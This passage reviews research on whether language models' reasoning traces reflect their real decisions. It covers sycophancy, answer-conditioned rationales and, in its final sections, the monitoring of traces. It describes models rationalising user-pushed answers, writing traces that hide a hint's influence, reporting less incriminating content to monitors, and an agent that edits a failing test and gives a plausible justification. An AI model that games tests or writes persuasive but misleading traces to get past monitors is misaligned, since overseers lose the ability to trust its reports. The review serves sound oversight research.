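To measure a sentence's influence, Duszenko cut the trace just before it, had the model finish the reasoning 20 times, and counted the correct answers. He then did the same with the sentence included:

> importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

A sentence that lowered the share by at least 50 points was a *sycophantic anchor*, and one that raised it by at least 50 was a correct-reasoning anchor. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of the 101 traces that ended in the user's wrong answer had a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the 408 that ended in the right one. Duszenko concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on single sentences, while correct reasoning depends on many.

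Much of that difference probably follows from the method. The model usually answered correctly despite the pressure, so most traces were likely from the start to end correctly. Suppose the share of correct answers starts at 80%. A trace that ends correctly can gain only 20 points overall, so no sentence in it can add 50 unless the share has first fallen, while a trace that ends in the user's answer has to lose all 80. If the share started at 20%, the correct traces might be the ones with strong anchors. The comparison may therefore distinguish unexpected outcomes from expected ones more than it distinguishes sycophancy from sound reasoning.

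The anchor counts are also odd. In the study, 1,462 sentences lowered the share by at least 50 points, and only 360 raised it by that much. Since the share can't go below zero, it would have had to rise repeatedly in small steps between the drops, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

Claude Opus 4.5 then sorted the sycophantic anchors into six types. The largest, at 41%, was "false rationalization", meaning plausible but incorrect reasoning. Another 22% simply deferred to the user, and 18% expressed confusion and then gave in. Claude saw each sentence without its context, was told that the sentence committed the model to a wrong suggestion, and had to choose one of the six types even if none fit. One of the paper's examples of false rationalization is the true statement that bacteria are everywhere, from the deep ocean to hot springs. That statement may have supported a wrong answer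 in context, as the true remarks about metal did in the spoon example, but 41% is at best a rough estimate of how often the model made up bad reasons.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested whether models that answer questions about images give in when a user asserts a wrong answer. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without this pressure. AI judges decided separately whether the model gave in in its reasoning and whether it did so in its answer. The table shows the results when the pressure came with the question.

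| Model | Neither gave in, answer right | Both gave in | Only the reasoning gave in, answer right | Only the answer gave in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 53.9% | 42.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.6% | 38.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37.4% | 58.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.2 | 62.1% | 36.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

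In the few remaining cases, the answer matched neither the truth nor the user's claim. Models almost never reasoned to the right answer and then gave the user's answer instead. When they adopted the user's answer, their reasoning changed too, so checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning would catch almost none of these errors. However, the same judges labeled both the answers and the reasoning, and a judge who sees that the answer has changed may be more likely to find fault with the reasoning.

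A model that gives in to a user isn't always abandoning something it knows. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push an answer three times and graded 103,939 replies, but not the reasoning traces behind them. With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles, and 77.0% of those about personal choices. On the hard puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time when they could usually solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they usually couldn't. So when the models gave in on these puzzles, they mostly had no settled answer to give up.

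The type of task explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the wording of the pressure explained almost none of it. Plain repetition worked 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than repetition with a fallacy (12.9%) or an emotional appeal (13.2%). Islam and colleagues likewise found that bluntly stating the wrong answer was the most effective of their five kinds of pressure.

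Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at their highest reasoning settings. Neither adopted a wrong answer on any logic or algebra problem. Claude's results are missing some of the largest problems because it ran out of space before replying, but the improvement remains among conversations that finished at both settings. Given enough reasoning, these models could check the user's claim. The small models in Duszenko's study also reasoned before answering, but they used some of that reasoning to justify the user's claim, so the ability to reason does not by itself ensure that a model checks the claim.

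### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Tests that use hints or pressure show that a model's reasons can follow its answer, but they don't show when the model settled on that answer. To find out, researchers can look for the answer in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the last piece of text before the model began to reason. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

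> w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

For a new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed along w. This *probe* predicted the model's final answer very well on some tasks. The usual score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles.

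A model with a high score may still be giving its real reasons. If it reads about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, it may detect the anachronism at once, settle on an answer because of it, and then cite it in the explanation.

The researchers therefore tried to push the model towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of w to its activations, or subtracting one, while it wrote. This *steering* often worked, and it worked better than an equally strong push in a random direction. It could also change the reasoning. When asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, one model began with a true statement and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

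The researchers call it confabulation when the model makes up a premise and the wrong answer follows from it. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. For example, a steered model was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall. It repeated this, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

A confabulated argument is dangerous because its coherence makes the error harder to notice. In a sample of 200 steered traces, an AI judge classed 47 as confabulation, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, 108 as both false and illogical, and five as sound. So only about a quarter of the sample gave a coherent defence of the wrong answer. Stronger steering produced more incoherence, which suggests that the model had partly stopped working when it produced some of these traces.

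Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier commitment. When they tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was much weaker on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect on any of them.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did steer reasoning models, but on a different kind of decision, whether to call an outside tool. A probe could predict this choice before the model started to write its reasoning, in some cases before the first word. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the reversed choice instead of arguing against it.

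Models seem to settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace: using a probe, stopping the model and making it answer, and having a monitor read the text so far. On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the first two were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became accurate only later. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor improved together as the reasoning went on.

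*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked a model's predicted answer through its reasoning trace. Even on hard tests, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the prediction had changed for the last time. That later reasoning may still be useful, since the prediction also stays the same when a model checks its answer and the check succeeds, and nobody can tell which change was the last until the trace is finished.

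A probe may also detect something other than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed the method of *Reasoning Theater* as closely as the researchers' resources allowed, but did not find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Just before a trace first mentioned an option that the model would later reject, the probe's prediction matched that option 79.4% of the time. It matched the eventual answer only 30.3% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The probe seems to have tracked what the model was about to write. The researchers offer this only as a description, because one of their control tests failed. They don't regard it as contradicting the earlier results, which came from larger models.

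### When the answer depends on the reasons

These experiments do not show that reasoning never determines the answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does not show this either, because its method, MATCHA, is designed to spoil a model's reasoning while leaving its answer correct. MATCHA makes small changes to a question by inserting random pieces of text, then replacing the most influential ones with others that should disrupt the reasoning further.

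In one example, Joan has nine balloons, Sally five and Jessica two. After the changes, which include some Chinese characters and a garbled name, the model still answers 16. It then writes out reasoning that counts Jessica's balloons twice and reaches 18, and adds that 18 doesn't match the answer given.

The model could notice the mismatch because it had answered first. Jiang and colleagues required this order so that damage to the reasoning couldn't affect the answer. Their experiments therefore show that reasons written afterwards can become incoherent while the answer stays the same. They can't show whether the answer would also stay the same if the reasoning came first, as it does in current reasoning models. Having a model write reasons for an answer it already has is also common when producing training data.

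The effect was also fairly small. Averaged over three sets of questions, MATCHA kept the answer right but made the reasoning wrong in 3.7% to 13.7% of cases, depending on the model. On one set of multi-step arithmetic problems, it succeeded 14.7% of the time with Llama-3-8B, but inserting random text with no further changes succeeded 10.0% of the time. On those problems, the answer went wrong far more often, in about 46% of cases.

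The same experiments also contain evidence that reasoning matters. When the five models had to answer before reasoning, they got 71% to 85% of the single-step arithmetic problems right but only 10% to 25% of the multi-step ones. A model that can't find the answer without working through the steps has no answer to rationalise before it does that work.

Cox and colleagues found the same pattern across their tasks. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic puzzles, where the probe did worst, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect.

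A model can settle on an answer early and still change it. Cox and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. On questions about anachronisms, the models changed their answers in 2% to 14% of cases, so they hardly needed the reasoning. When the researchers instead substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases. On questions about acceptable behaviour, the flawed reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

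Researchers can also insert a single thought into a trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), an inserted thought might be that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such insertions affected the models' answers, but the explanations the models gave afterwards were misleading because they didn't disclose this influence.

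Islam and colleagues ran the most direct test under pressure from a user. They chose questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, and replaced the reasoning that gave in with correct reasoning the same model had written without pressure. The user's wrong claim stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a new answer. On mathematical problems with diagrams, 79.2% of the answers became correct again, though some models may have copied a conclusion already stated in the restored reasoning. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, where copying was just as easy, only 31.4% of the answers recovered. On most of those questions, the models repeated the user's answer even though their own correct reasoning had been restored.

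## Producing rationales that fit only one answer

Many questions have known answers, but few come with worked reasoning that developers can use as training data. Developers usually have a model attempt each question several times, keep the reasoning traces that reach the right answer, and train a model on those. When every attempt fails, they sometimes show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, as in the self-taught reasoner, a 2022 method.

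Giving the model the answer in advance encourages reasons that would have supported any answer. The filter keeps every trace that ends with the supplied answer, and the model can copy that answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote first. If the answer key contained a mistake, the model would write reasoning for the mistake, and the filter would keep it.

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that had to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries. It wrote that the back is a part of the body and is not a fruit, so the person would not enjoy it. Neither fact favours "no" over "yes". The researchers also checked 100 rationales by GPT-3 and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer.

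### Choosing words that a rival makes unlikely

SCOTT's remedy is *contrastive decoding*, which compares two sets of probabilities each time the model writes a token:

1. Give the model the question, the right answer and the rationale so far, and record the probability of every possible next token.
2. Replace the right answer with an empty space or a wrong answer, and record the probabilities again.
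3. Score each token, pick the one with the highest score, add it to the rationale and repeat.

The score is

> log P(token | right answer) + log [P(token | right answer) ÷ P(token | replacement)]

The first term keeps the text fluent. The second is high for tokens that become more likely because of the right answer.

Suppose a rationale about the two spoons begins "The spoons have". The next word could be "different" (ways of exchanging heat), "reached" (room temperature) or "lost" (heat at different rates). With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores are:

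| Next word | Probability given "neither" | Probability given "metal" | Score when arguing for "neither" | Score when arguing for "metal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| different | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.14 | −0.47 |
| reached | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −4.42 |
| lost | 0.10 | 0.40 | −3.69 | 0.47 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks the most probable word. For both answers that word is "different", so greedy decoding starts a rationale that would fit either one. Contrastive decoding instead picks "reached" when the answer is "neither".

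Wang and colleagues used a model with 20 billion parameters, GPT-NeoX, and had people rate 100 rationales from each method for yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Adds new information | Justifies the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 65% | 48% |
| Contrast with an empty answer | 77% | 58% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 82% | 63% |

The improvement is substantial, but more than a third of the best rationales still didn't justify their answers. The raters also agreed with one another only fairly well. In the strawberry example, contrasting "no" with "yes" produced the rationale that the spine supports the body, so someone with back pain couldn't pick strawberries.

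On all four sets of questions, the rationales were also better than greedy or human-written ones at helping another model predict the right answer. Wang and colleagues call this measure LAS, but their formula measures only the gain in accuracy and doesn't adjust for label leakage. Leakage is a particular risk here because the word "no" is much more likely when the supplied answer is "no", so contrastive decoding favours it. The ratings for new information suggest that leakage doesn't explain the whole improvement.

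A more specific rationale isn't necessarily a better argument, either. When asked why a dozen pickles are not good for easing hypertension, the model wrote that the recommended daily intake of sodium is 2,400 mg and that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. At face value, that is only about a fifth of the recommended intake, which hardly counts against the pickles. The paper still includes this among its examples of contrastive rationales that people rated above the greedy versions.

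### The same help for the wrong answer

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. In the spoon example, swapping the two answers makes "lost" the best next word, and the rationale then supports "metal" just as specifically.

Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the large model a wrong answer as if it were correct, collected the resulting rationales, and trained a smaller model to give the wrong answer after reading them. They marked these examples with a keyword so that the smaller model wouldn't confuse them with ordinary ones. They wanted to stop the smaller model from ignoring its own rationale and answering from the question alone.

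This made the smaller model's answers depend more on its rationales. When the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in a rationale, accuracy fell more for a model trained this way than for one trained without the wrong-answer examples. For a model trained on human-written rationales, it fell by as little as 1.1 percentage points on one dataset. Overall accuracy was about the same with every kind of training data, so the gain was in faithfulness.

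Contrastive decoding should therefore improve the answer-swap margin, because it selects words that fit one answer and not the other. But this is no reason to expect a better rival-rationale score, because the method helps the explainer equally with every answer. A judge might even find it harder to choose, because a vague case for "metal" would become specific.

*RLCSD* (2026) uses the same contrast in reinforcement learning. A model scores each token of an attempted solution by how much more likely the token is after a correct solution than after an incorrect one. Using a single incorrect solution made the scores unstable, because wrong solutions may contain completely different mistakes, so the method uses a group of incorrect solutions.

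### What a model learns from these traces

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much showing a model the answer harms the reasoning it writes as training data. Qwen3-8B wrote two reasoning traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one without seeing the answer and one after being given the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. All the traces reached the correct answer. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set.

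| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written towards the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The model had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on its own unaided traces did not lower that score, while training on the others lowered it a lot. Shortening the unaided traces to match the length of the others made almost no difference. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which require less working out, the two copies performed about equally.

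Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue towards the answer, rather than from showing it the answer. When the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, the losses were 1.3 and 0.7 points.

Of the traces written to reach a given answer, 47.4% stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the unaided traces. A copy of the model trained only on the early-answer traces scored 64.2%. When the researchers deleted only the line in which each trace first stated the answer and trained again, the score was 88.8%.

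The model could solve all 935 problems without help, whereas developers usually supply the answer for problems it can't solve. When Lee and colleagues supplied the answer only after failed attempts, they found a smaller loss of 4.0 points. These results concern what a model learns from the traces and don't show whether anyone would find equally good traces for wrong answers convincing.

Another approach hides the answer from the model writing the rationale and uses the answer only for scoring. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) explains *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model attempts a problem unaided. A second copy of the model, which is given the reference solution, computes next-token probabilities at every point in the attempt, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards these.

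The second copy isn't always a good guide, even when it knows the answer. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), training lowered accuracy when that copy saw only the final answer, and worked better when it saw the solution to an unrelated problem. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) examined one system in which the average scores for correct attempts (−0.033) and incorrect ones (−0.050) were both negative, so the scores barely distinguished the two. In a second system, trained on biology questions, the scores separated correct from incorrect attempts better, and the training succeeded.

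### Three measures of anchoring

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how strongly a trace depends on the answer its writer was given. They call this dependence anchoring, by analogy with the human bias of that name. Their questions came from people chatting with language models, and each "answer" was a complete reply written by another model. They use three measures:

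- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the trace. Words already in the question don't count, and rarer words count for more.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token while it writes.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer.

For trajectory anchoring, let Q be the question, A the answer, and R the trace written so far. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, H, which is higher when more continuations are plausible. The measure is the average over the trace of

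> H(next token | Q, R) − H(next token | Q, A, R)

If four continuations are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If seeing the answer leaves only two equally likely continuations, the entropy is 1 bit, so the difference at that point is 1 bit. Peng and colleagues calculated this difference at five points in each trace to save computation.

For probabilistic anchoring, let s be how surprising the answer's tokens are on average, in bits. With R now standing for the whole trace, the measure is

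> [s(A | Q) − s(A | Q, R)] ÷ s(A | Q)

with negative values set to zero. If the trace lowers the average surprise from 2 bits to 1.5, the score is 0.25.

The researchers compared four methods: an ordinary request for reasoning, two requests to hide the answer, and their own method, which first writes a plan, or skeleton. The stronger of the two requests to hide the answer threatened the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" if it leaked anything. The researchers rescaled the scores in the table so that 0 matches traces written without the answer and 50 is the middle of the four methods.

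| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but increased the answer's influence on the writing by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They hypothesize that a model has to keep checking the answer to avoid revealing it, but leave tests of the model's internal activity to later work.

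The increase is not well established. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the simpler instruction and to 50.4 with the threats. Two other versions of the instruction produced slightly less anchoring than the ordinary request. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, and the apparent increase largely disappeared when the researchers recalibrated that measure. It is safer to conclude that hiding the answer's words does little to reduce its influence.

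### Planning the steps without the results

The skeleton method separates the structure of the reasoning from its conclusions. The model first writes a numbered list of steps, each with a label such as "planning", "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack". A step should describe an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from this list. It can see the answer throughout, but the list it follows is supposed to contain little of that answer.

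Models didn't always follow the format, so Peng and colleagues also trained a large model to produce skeletons and traces reliably. They then trained smaller models on the traces from each method. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training traces | ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
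| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, from the trained model | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The skeleton traces were better training data than the alternatives. But Qwen3-8B had scored 70.0 on AIME before this training, so even the best traces made it much worse at competition mathematics. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the training questions, which contained little comparable mathematics.

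The skeleton prompt also asks for many other things, such as caveats, comparisons and checks at difficult steps, and some of the gain over the ordinary prompt may come from those requests. The ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when the model wrote the skeleton and the reasoning together instead of finishing the skeleton first, which is some evidence that the skeleton itself matters.

### Should a trace make its answer easy to guess?

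A rationale that makes its answer more likely gets a high score on REV, the measure that compares a rationale with a vacuous one. It also gets a high probabilistic anchoring score, for much the same reason, but a high anchoring score counts against it. The sound argument about the spoons does well on REV, but its anchoring score could suggest that the writer had worked backwards.

The conflict is less severe for the long replies that Peng and colleagues used. A request can have many equally good replies, so sound reasoning needn't reveal the wording of any one of them. Traces written without the reply reduced the surprise in predicting it by only about 0.3%, compared with about 5 or 6% for traces written with the reply in view. Much of the difference presumably comes from details of the reply that the question didn't require. But when a question has a single short answer, a successful derivation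 should make that answer obvious by the end.

Peng and colleagues considered whether their skeleton traces score low only because they contain less information. They argue against this explanation because the traces improve later performance and still point to the right kind of response. An AI judge rated 98.9% of them as matching the response's general aim, compared with 99.4% to 99.6% for the other methods. The performance gains are better evidence, since a trace can match the general aim even if its reasons are weak.

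Lee and colleagues' results suggest checking how early in a trace the answer can be recovered. A trace that reveals the answer in the first paragraph has probably skipped the derivation, while one that makes it clear only at the end may have derived it. The skeleton method has a mixed record by this standard. By the end of the trace, the answer was less predictable from its traces than from ordinary ones, but after the first tenth it was slightly more predictable.

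Another of Peng and colleagues' checks shows the same tension. They kept a question fixed, changed the answer shown to the model, and had it write a new trace. On a scale where 1 means two traces share no content words, the average change was 0.90 with the ordinary prompt and 0.86 with skeletons. They take the smaller change as a good sign, because the supplied answer affected the text less. But it is useful only if the reasons still favour the answer, since a trace that didn't change at all would fit both answers equally well, like the generic remark that materials exchange heat differently.

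### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

None of these measures shows that the reasons are true. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this by showing models the correct answer to each question and comparing their explanations of why it was correct with reference reasoning. It used two sets of questions that require several facts. The explanations often did not match the reference, even on questions the models could answer correctly unaided. They left out key facts or included faulty or irrelevant reasoning. Giving models the evidence helped a lot on one set and less consistently on the other.

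A rationale can differ from a reference and still be sound, however. *Judging the Justification* makes this objection and proposes a way to train AI judges without reference explanations. The judges compare two responses to a request and explain which is better. The method, DeCert, samples eight judgments for each comparison, breaks each rationale into separate claims, and scores it in three ways:

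- *Soundness*: whether the evidence supports each claim and each inference follows. A claim is only as good as the weakest claim it rests on.
- *Coverage*: whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses. Another model lists these differences without seeing the judgments.
- *Decision support*: whether the points that survive checking are enough to justify the verdict, even on the least favourable reading.

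A geometric mean combines the scores, so a rationale can't make up for poor coverage with excellent soundness. A correct verdict always outranks an incorrect one. When all eight verdicts are correct, training on the answer alone can't distinguish them, but DeCert can still teach the judge to prefer the best rationale over the worst.

These extra comparisons improved the verdicts too. With them added to ordinary training, a judge got 52.9% of cases right in both orders of presentation on one test, up from 46.7%, and 42.6% on another, up from 39.1%. With the full method, the share of rationales containing a conclusion that didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Generic claims of correctness without evidence were harder to remove and fell from 35.0% to 25.1%.

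The independent list of issues is the part most relevant to rival answers, because it prevents a judge arguing for the worse response from choosing which differences matter. The judge has to address the strongest points against its verdict or lose marks for coverage. This protection depends on the models that make the list and check the claims, and a rationale can still score well if they accept an invented fact.

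The researchers also edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. Before training, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases and in 34.0% repeated a claim that was no longer true. After training with DeCert, the figures were 88.9% and 11.1%. The researchers do not treat this as proof that the rationales are faithful, but it does show that far fewer of them would have stayed the same regardless of the evidence.

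## What this means for monitoring reasoning traces

A monitor that reads reasoning traces has much the same problem as a person judging a rationale. A trace helps only if it reads differently when the model is misbehaving. If the traces are equally reassuring either way, they don't help the monitor detect misbehavior and may make it too trusting.

### Why developers read traces

OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents has a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation between the activation probes and the human responders. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors everything the model does in internal use, including its reasoning traces, and monitors outside customers' use whenever the model works with tools.

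Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that one reason to expect traces to be informative is that models need them for hard tasks. A transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it as text and read it back, so a long enough chain of steps must pass through the trace. People can usually read that text because the model learned to write from human language.

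The other reason is that models often write down thoughts they could have kept out of the trace. Korbak and colleagues cite misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers usually reward only the final answer, so a trace can contain intentions that the model has learned not to show in its answers. Rewarding traces for looking harmless could make bad traces look like good ones.

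A stated plan to misbehave is much stronger evidence of misbehaviour than the absence of one is of safety. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and states its plan in 60 of those traces. A monitor flags all 60, along with 5 of the 9,900 harmless tasks. A flag then raises the chance of misbehaviour from 1% to 92%, but the lack of a flag lowers it only to 0.4%. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety on tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

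Some models' traces also reveal less than others'. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces, though this finding comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on traces, some of the drop could be because Astra's traces reveal less. However, OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better at staying within its authorised limits.

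OpenAI has also studied how well models reason without a trace and how well they control what a trace contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control over the trace. These trends would weaken both of Korbak and colleagues' reasons.

### The same cases with and without the trace

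To find out whether traces help, a researcher can have one monitor judge the same cases twice, once with the trace and once without it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define the uplift from reading traces as

> uplift = score with the prompt and the trace − score with the prompt alone

Monitoring depends on the conditional mutual information between the trace and the output, given the prompt. This quantity is zero if, for every prompt, the model writes the same mix of traces whatever output follows. In that case, a monitor can't learn anything about the output from the trace that it couldn't learn from the prompt alone. Even when the trace does contain extra information, a weak monitor may fail to extract it.

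A developer who already monitors outputs should compare monitoring the output and trace together with monitoring the output alone, because the prompt alone is too easy a baseline to beat. In Anwar and colleagues' set-up, the prompt and output together determine whether the behaviour was bad, for example whether a program bypasses its tests. A perfect monitor that saw both would not need the trace, but a real one might still gain from it, because the trace could lead it to a line of code it would otherwise have missed.

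A single score can still hide the trace's effect. Cai and colleagues found this with AI judges, which accepted more answers without clearly getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The invented figures below show how this could happen with a monitor. Accepting a case here means passing it as harmless, so a lower c means a more lenient monitor.

| What the monitor sees | Harmless cases passed | Harmful cases passed | d′ | c |
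| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output only | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Output and revealing traces | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Output and merely persuasive traces | 93% | 69% | 0.98 | −0.99 |

The revealing traces double d′ and barely change c. The persuasive traces leave d′ unchanged and make the monitor miss many more harmful cases. But if only 1% of cases are harmful, accuracy rises from about 84% to 93% with the revealing traces and to 92% with the persuasive ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see two similar improvements.

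*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that a small monitor sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning trace, even though it had flagged the same answer without the trace. A stronger monitor rarely did this. The paper counted these reversals only for answers that broke the rules. Calculating d′ and c would also require data on how the traces changed the monitor's verdicts on acceptable answers.

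The best value of c depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again. A developer could also make the monitor stricter to offset the effect of persuasive traces, but in the example this would only return the monitor to how it performed without them.

### Revealing a fact or making a case

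Suppose a programming agent is supposed to fix a program that fails a test, and it changes the test instead. Its trace might contain either of these passages:

> I can't get the function to work, so I'll change the test to expect the wrong value.

> The expected value in this test looks out of date. Changing it will keep the tests consistent with the program.

The first trace contains a plan that would be very unusual in a trace of honest work. The second gives reasons for the change, and an agent correcting a test that really was out of date could write the same thing. A monitor can check the claim about the expected value, but only with the program's documentation. Traces that contain only arguments are common when a model gives in to a user, because its reasoning usually changes along with its answer.

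A disclosed fact is useful to the extent that it appears more often in bad cases than in good ones. A model can mention an expert's hint and then reject it, so a mention is weaker evidence than a statement that the model followed the hint. Monitoring also requires enough honest traces to estimate how often they contain the same words.

An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor, depending on what is wrong with it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The answer is right, and a close reader can spot the inconsistency. They also discuss research showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, although its explanation describes adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues consider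 traces that omit such shortcuts incomplete rather than false, and usable after validation.

A trace is called actively misleading when a hint decided the answer but the trace gives other reasons for it. This is the worst case for a monitor because the trace omits the hint's influence, which the monitor needs to detect, and gives what looks like an explanation instead.

### Which features carry information

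*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that coherent reasoning is a less reliable sign of knowledge in models than in people. It lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including logical coherence, checking one's steps and going back to correct mistakes. GPT-4.1 then marked where each element appeared in about 192,000 traces from 18 sources and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

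Logical coherence was among the most frequent elements in every model's traces. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they talked more about what they did and didn't know, but models' traces were still highly coherent when their answers were wrong. The elements as a whole also predicted correctness better for people than for models. A monitor that has learned from human reasoning to treat incoherence as a sign of error may therefore miss many of a model's mistakes.

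The order of the elements may be more informative. When people and models reasoned successfully, they first identified the problem's important features and constraints, but models most often began building a solution straight away. Li, Kargupta and colleagues then told models to follow the patterns found in successful traces. For the strongest models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but weaker models became less accurate.

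This is some evidence that the order affects the result. However, many of these problems have no single right answer, so GPT-4.1 graded the responses by comparing them with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and higher scores may partly reflect similarity to Claude's response. The order could also become less useful to a monitor if developers told every model to follow it, since traces that led to wrong answers would then have that structure too.

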